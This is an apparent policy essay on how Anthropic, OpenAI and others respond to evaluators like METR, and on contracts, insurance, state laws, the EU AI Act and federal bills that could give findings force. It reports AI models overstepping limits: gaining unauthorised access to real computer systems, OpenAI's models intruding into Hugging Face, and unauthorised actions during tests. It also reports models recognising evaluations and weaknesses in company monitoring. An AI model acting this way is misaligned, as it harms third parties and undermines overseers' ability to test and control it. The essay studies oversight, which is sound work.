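The August report also showed Anthropic's response to METR's doubts about the alignment assessment. METR had warned in both 2025 and March 2026 that models might recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

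Admitting the problem made the report more honest but did not solve it. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment for METR on 20 October and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although their best guess was still that the risk was low. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had less information than METR had for the earlier reviews.

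Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples the company had left out of the public report.

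A conclusion based on limited capabilities becomes less reliable with each new model. The report described the situation as of 15 July, more than three months before METR published this review. Between those dates, METR evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic is not known to have changed anything in response to this review. It had announced better access for METR five days earlier, but not in response to the criticism. Anthropic could not have met the main objection quickly, because researchers still have no reliable way to measure this kind of risk.

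METR's next review, on 5 November, covered the section on automated research that it had criticised in May. This time, METR could also use its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

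Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the study team, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have "already been crossed". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

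This is the closest METR has come to telling Anthropic that one of the company's rules should have taken effect. Anthropic is not known to have changed its position on the July models. The company had some grounds for keeping that position, since METR had found it plausible but not certain that the models had crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz had predicted something like this in his commentary on the August report. He expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expected companies to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that was technically below the threshold. If he is right about both, companies act on their own judgement of the danger and the thresholds have little influence. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when it seems silly, and accept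 some real disadvantages, because commitments are supposed to work that way.

### What changed after the summer's incidents

Companies made larger changes after incidents. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion by OpenAI's models a month earlier.

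METR's investigation at OpenAI probably played a smaller part in this decision than the incident itself. OpenAI announced the decision eight days before METR published its findings. The investigators had already spoken to the company privately, so they may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and members of Congress were calling for hearings, which would have been reason enough to act.

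After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company changed over the following month. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by its models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It announced these changes while still planning METR's independent review, so METR's conclusions could not have prompted them.

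Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after these incidents. Slower training can delay better models, so this was a bigger sacrifice than any company is known to have made in response to METR's reviews.

Before the summer, METR had warned of a related danger in its review of four companies, saying that a small rogue deployment was possible. No company is known to have slowed its training because of that warning, but OpenAI did so within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because METR had not expected such a deployment to be very hard to shut down.

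METR made one contribution to Anthropic's response before reading any of the evidence. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which revealed the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

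Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so if it had not been preparing for an outside review. A count of METR's published findings would therefore leave out this benefit of the review.

Outside evaluators had also helped cause the incidents. All four took place in tests built by the same partner, whose system contained the configuration error. In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Evaluators need to run dangerous tests to discover dangerous behaviour, so their work will directly cause some incidents.

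### Cheap repairs, revised documents and costly decisions

The companies' responses fall into three groups: minor fixes that take some staff time or computing power but do not delay a product, revised documents that correct what the company tells the public or its reviewers, and decisions that give up revenue or time in the race with competitors.

Cheap repairs can happen very quickly. Anthropic fixed one fault in its internal monitoring within a day of METR reporting it.

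| Response | Type | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixes a fault in its monitoring | Cheap repair | METR's work inside the company |
| Anthropic widens its search for incidents to 481 million transcripts | Cheap repair | Preparing material for METR, which exposed a fourth incident |
| Anthropic corrects its account of pressure on models' reasoning | Revised document | METR's question in 2025 |
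| Anthropic revises its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Revised document | METR's review of the first version |
| Anthropic prepares changes to its section on automated research | Revised document | METR's review in May 2026 |
| OpenAI slows its development of new models | Costly decision | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic slows some of its reinforcement learning | Costly decision | Incidents in its own tests |

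All the responses that can be traced mainly to METR are repairs or revisions. They are still useful, because a working monitor may stop an accident and a correct account of how Anthropic trained its models helps every later reviewer. But a company that wanted to protect its reputation with little effort would probably have made the same changes.

Anthropic has made costly decisions for other reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic business, including delaying its Mythos model and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. He says Anthropic adopted the safeguards after worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations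 forced several of them.

These examples are evidence that AI companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But no outside review is known to have caused the delay to Mythos or the safeguards.

There is also no known case of an outside review stopping or delaying a model's release. X-Risk Daily reported in August that OpenAI had delayed a release, citing a safety review, but no outside evaluator is known to have caused the delay. A company might postpone a launch after a private warning and never disclose the warning. METR's early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic took place under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders might not have heard about any delay the tests caused.

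METR's reviews of risk reports could hardly have delayed the releases of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, because all three models were in public use before METR finished reviewing the reports about them. A review could delay a launch only if it started earlier and the company waited for the result.

METR also agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk was low or very low, so it never gave the company a reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic accepted corrections that were easy to accept, but the reviews are weak evidence about what it would do if METR concluded that a valuable new model was too dangerous to release.

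### Companies with no reviews to read

Nearly everything known about how companies respond to reviewers comes from companies that chose to give them access. METR was able to review several of Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic wrote them and shared internal versions. METR has also received access and free tokens from xAI, but its published list of fifteen model evaluations includes no xAI models.

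A company that expects a reviewer to find something terrible is less likely to invite one. If the companies with the weakest precautions stay away, the published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is. A company that takes part can also quote METR's agreement that its models pose little risk, an endorsement that unreviewed companies lack.

Yet openness can make an individual company look worse. Mowshowitz lists mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including training directly on misaligned behaviour and letting agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. He found some of the disclosures alarming but became slightly more positive about the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

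Few readers will allow for how much each company disclosed. Someone who ranked companies by their published faults would put Anthropic near the bottom, and would find much less fault with a competitor that published no risk reports and admitted no outside reviewers. If customers and legislators judge companies this way, companies will protect their reputations best by keeping reviewers out.

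## Ways of attaching consequences to a reviewer's findings

An AI company can avoid bad reports by keeping reviewers out, and usually nobody has a duty to respond when it does. If it lets them in, it can often ignore what they find. Both choices become riskier for the company if someone besides the reviewer, such as a company director, an insurer, a state attorney general or a federal regulator, has promised to act on a finding or is legally required to.

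### Escalation inside the company and to government

METR's public account of its March 2026 test of Anthropic's monitoring describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic refuses to fix a flaw. Charnock and colleagues want companies and evaluators to agree beforehand on a route for escalating concerns from a safety officer to the board and, in exceptional cases, to government.

At Anthropic, the safety officer would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would have a formal duty to review the findings and oversee the response. But a company's own employee may want to play down an awkward finding, or may lack the influence to get anything expensive done. The New York Times reported in September that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"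 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than a safety officer. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that the committee could order safety measures, up to halting a model's release, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company but can appoint a majority of its directors.

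Neither body has to act on an evaluator's finding, and formal power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. A committee that halted a profitable launch on METR's advice could face similar pressure.

An evaluator may also not learn until its next visit that the company ignored a finding. Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. A fixed deadline would avoid some arguments about this. For example, the contract could require any serious finding to go to the board if managers have not fixed or answered it within 30 days.

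The evaluator would report a concern to government only in cases such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. It would send a special report, largely unredacted, to an agency named in the contract. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to keep any legal right they have to report wrongdoing, whatever their contract says about confidentiality.

The effect of a report to government depends on who receives it. The American government's AI testing centre has experts who could understand the report, but it cannot fine a company or block a model. In the European Union, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then investigate and has strong powers if it finds a problem, but the alert does not oblige it to use them.

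### Contracts, insurance and certificates

Private companies can attach consequences to a review without any new law. For example, the contracts that let merchants accept credit cards require them to follow security rules written by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies. Large merchants need a yearly assessment, in which the assessor only has to report what it found. If a merchant breaks the rules, the card companies can fine the bank that handles its payments, and the bank usually passes the cost on to the merchant.

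AI companies also depend on business partners. Several sell their models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could refuse to offer a model while its developer has unresolved serious findings. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they could lose money by enforcing such a rule. A health service or defence ministry that buys AI would have less to lose from enforcing one.

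Insurers have a more direct interest in safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. An AI insurer could ask for an evaluator's report before offering cover, and charge more if the report was unfavorable.

Insurance works poorly for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a model does $500 million or $50 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. A developer can also go without insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. They also want governments that buy AI to require developers to have explicit cover for those risks.

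A certificate from a private verifier has consequences if buyers, insurers or courts treat certified companies better. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits, so losing the certificate would increase a company's legal risk. Certificates for AI would need to expire quickly, since a developer might change a model soon after it passed. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

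The more valuable a certificate is, the more a company will want a verifier that grants it easily. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American rules allowed banks and other investors to treat highly rated securities as relatively safe. The sellers paid for the ratings, and the rating agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. An accreditation body could disqualify a verifier that behaved like this, but it would have to notice the problem early enough to prevent the harm.

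### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Basu reports that the document is one page long and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". One layer is evaluators from outside the company, and another is independent oversight by the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

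The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Due by | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
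| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether the company is complying |

Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task and still be waiting for the results a year later. The promise about the board meeting is weaker still, because a company that never holds the meeting can say it aimed to.

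Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators, so they need to do little to meet the first deadline. It could matter more at Nvidia and SpaceX, which did not take part in METR's review of four companies.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Nobody has to act if an auditor reports that a company has broken a commitment.

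The administration could still create difficulties for a company that embarrassed it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

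The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. A company might keep its promises to avoid such rules, much as American nuclear operators listened to their own institute because a regulator backed it. But at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A company that believed him would have little reason to fear new laws.

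### How a law can turn a company's promise into a duty

American regulators already punish companies for breaking some promises that no law required them to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2012 it issued an order against Facebook after accusing the company of breaking such promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC concluded that it had violated the order.

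*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC could in principle treat a false claim about safety testing as deceptive, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions. That is easier to show for a promise to keep customers' messages private than for a promise to test whether a model could help someone else make a weapon.

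California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with safety promises directly. It covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, and works in three steps:

1. The company must publish a safety framework covering certain subjects, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.
2. It must follow that framework.
3. If it does not, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

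The company still decides most of what it promises, but once it publishes a promise, it has a legal duty to keep it. If METR reported that a model ran for three months without the monitoring promised in the company's framework, the attorney general could demand the company's records instead of relying on METR's redacted report. A court would then decide whether the company broke its framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that denied a breach it knew about could face a second penalty.

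New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly third-party audit, which makes it harder for a company to avoid review by not inviting a reviewer. But the company still hires its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under a system that produced many false readings. The audit also covers compliance with the law, so a company could pass it with a framework that did little to keep people safe.

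California's penalty is too small to change many decisions by itself. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company gained 100 by breaking its promise and expected publicity to cost it 40. If those figures are in millions of dollars, a $1 million fine would raise the expected cost from $40 million to $40.2 million, or to $40.5 million if the attorney general fined the company whenever the reviewer detected a breach. A company that committed many separate violations could owe much more. An official finding of wrongdoing could also drive away a company's customers and staff, especially if the company had publicly said that METR was mistaken.

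The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises "appropriate" checks of its monitoring, rather than daily ones, probably cannot break its promise. A California company can also weaken its framework without permission, though it must publish the new version with an explanation within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It gave other reasons for the change, but legal risk alone would have given a company reason to do the same.

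Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum standards themselves. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote that the companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding government standards.

### Stronger powers in the European Union

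The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised in public. Companies can use the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

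Signatories to the code must write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless their model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or they search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

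The European Commission can fine a company for refusing to give it access to a model, so a company cannot protect itself by keeping the Commission's evaluators out. A private evaluator such as METR has no legal right of access. It could pass its findings to the AI Office, which could then use its own powers to obtain the evidence. But the office would have to decide that the case was worth pursuing, possibly against a company with far more engineers and lawyers.

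### Who could evaluate a model and who could block it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the United States needed to go beyond transparency laws. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks.

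Amodei would let a government agency or private organisations do the testing, but the government would have to authorise and inspect any private testers. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Congress has moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were under discussion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

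Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | How the government could block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
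| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluators under a system set up by the new regulator | By using a power to stop dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluators under a system set up by the new regulator | By refusing the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Remain |
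| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | By using a power to stop dangerous models | Remain |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who would not need a licence | By showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk | It would override some |

The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as setting uniform national standards, including independent audits, to avoid differing state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

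The SAFE AI Act would go further than the others in some respects. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, which would give insurers more reason to care about an evaluator's report. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in an industry where models improve every few months.

The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. In October, METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but called the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a regulator could refuse approval because the company had not shown that its model was safe enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the same finding would probably not let the government block anything, because uncertainty about a risk does not prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

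Anthropic's draft is much weaker than what Amodei asked for in June. He wanted the government to authorise private evaluators and to block models that did not meet high safety standards. The draft would let unlicensed evaluators do the testing and make the government prove its case in court. Requiring a court's agreement would at least give companies some protection from political favouritism, which Amodei also wanted. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

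Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. If they are right, officials already have considerable influence over when a model comes out, even though the review framework is voluntary. Under a statute, companies and the public would at least know the criteria and how to appeal.

### Would sanctions make companies less candid?

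A company that expects to be punished for what an evaluator finds has a reason to show the evaluator less. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to take part if evaluators can report directly to government. In 2025, Anthropic admitted that it might have given METR a wrong answer about its models' training. If an admission like that could lead to a large fine, the company's lawyers might insist on answering every question themselves and say as little as the law allowed.

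Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that the fear of losing access is a much weaker argument against a law that requires access than against adding sanctions to a voluntary scheme. An American nuclear operator, for example, cannot shut inspectors out after a critical inspection. A legal duty would also cover companies that have never invited a reviewer, and these may have the most to hide.

A law can make a company hand over its monitoring records and punish it for destroying them, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention informally that the records leave out the most important system. Evaluators need both kinds of information, and heavy penalties could make it harder to get what people would otherwise volunteer.

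Aviation has partly overcome people's reluctance to report safety problems when a regulator could punish them. In 1975, the FAA set up a reporting scheme for pilots and others, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. It removes the names of the people who send them. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

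AI laws could similarly distinguish mistakes from concealment. A company that found a gap in its monitoring and reported it promptly might face no fine, while one that hid the gap from an evaluator would face a large one. An engineer could speak to METR without risking punishment for an honest mistake, and METR would still report deliberate breaches to the regulator. California has taken a small step in this direction by exempting companies' incident reports from its public records law, so that they can tell the state about a problem without immediately making it public.

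Protection for companies that report their own violations needs a limit. Without one, a company could break the same promise every month, report itself each time, and avoid punishment. The FAA denies its waiver to anyone it has found in violation during the previous five years, and an AI law could include a similar rule.

### When the body with the power to block gets it wrong

When a reviewer that can only publish its findings makes a mistake, it damages reputations, including its own, whereas the same mistake by a regulator can keep a useful model off the market or lead to official approval of a dangerous one.

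Even a fairly accurate test could lead to many wrong decisions if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and would let two dangerous models through.

The regulator could retest the blocked models and release those that passed. If the two tests made their errors independently, it would block only about 10 safe models but release about four dangerous ones instead of two. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the disasters would be. The two tests might also share a weakness, since a model that recognised one could well recognise the other.

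A temporary hold would reduce the harm from false alarms. A regulator could delay a release for a few weeks while a second team examined the evidence, and let the company appeal to a court if the hold became permanent. But if the company was already using the model internally, blocking its release would not reduce the danger inside the company.

Good decisions also require people who understand the models. A regulator would have to recruit from the same small group as METR, Apollo Research and the AI companies, and would usually pay less than the companies do. Brundage and colleagues want to train and accredit more private auditors, but they warn against growing so fast that quality suffers. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information for complicated decisions, which is one reason he once preferred transparency laws.

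The FAA always had the power to block an unsafe aircraft, but it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding it. The agency relied too heavily on the industry's expertise. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, including work on the flight control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

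Politicians can capture a regulator too. In November 2026, officials at the US government's AI testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that could block models might delay a critic's product or approve a friend's. The risk grows with the centre's powers, since a centre that can only test and advise is much less useful to a politician who wants to do either.

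Governments can make such abuse harder by separating the evaluation of a model from the decision to block it. A regulator could assign evaluators it did not employ, publish their findings before making its decision, and explain in writing any disagreement with those findings. An evaluator like METR would then check the regulator as well as the company. If officials approved a model that the evaluators considered dangerous, the public would know before the model came out.
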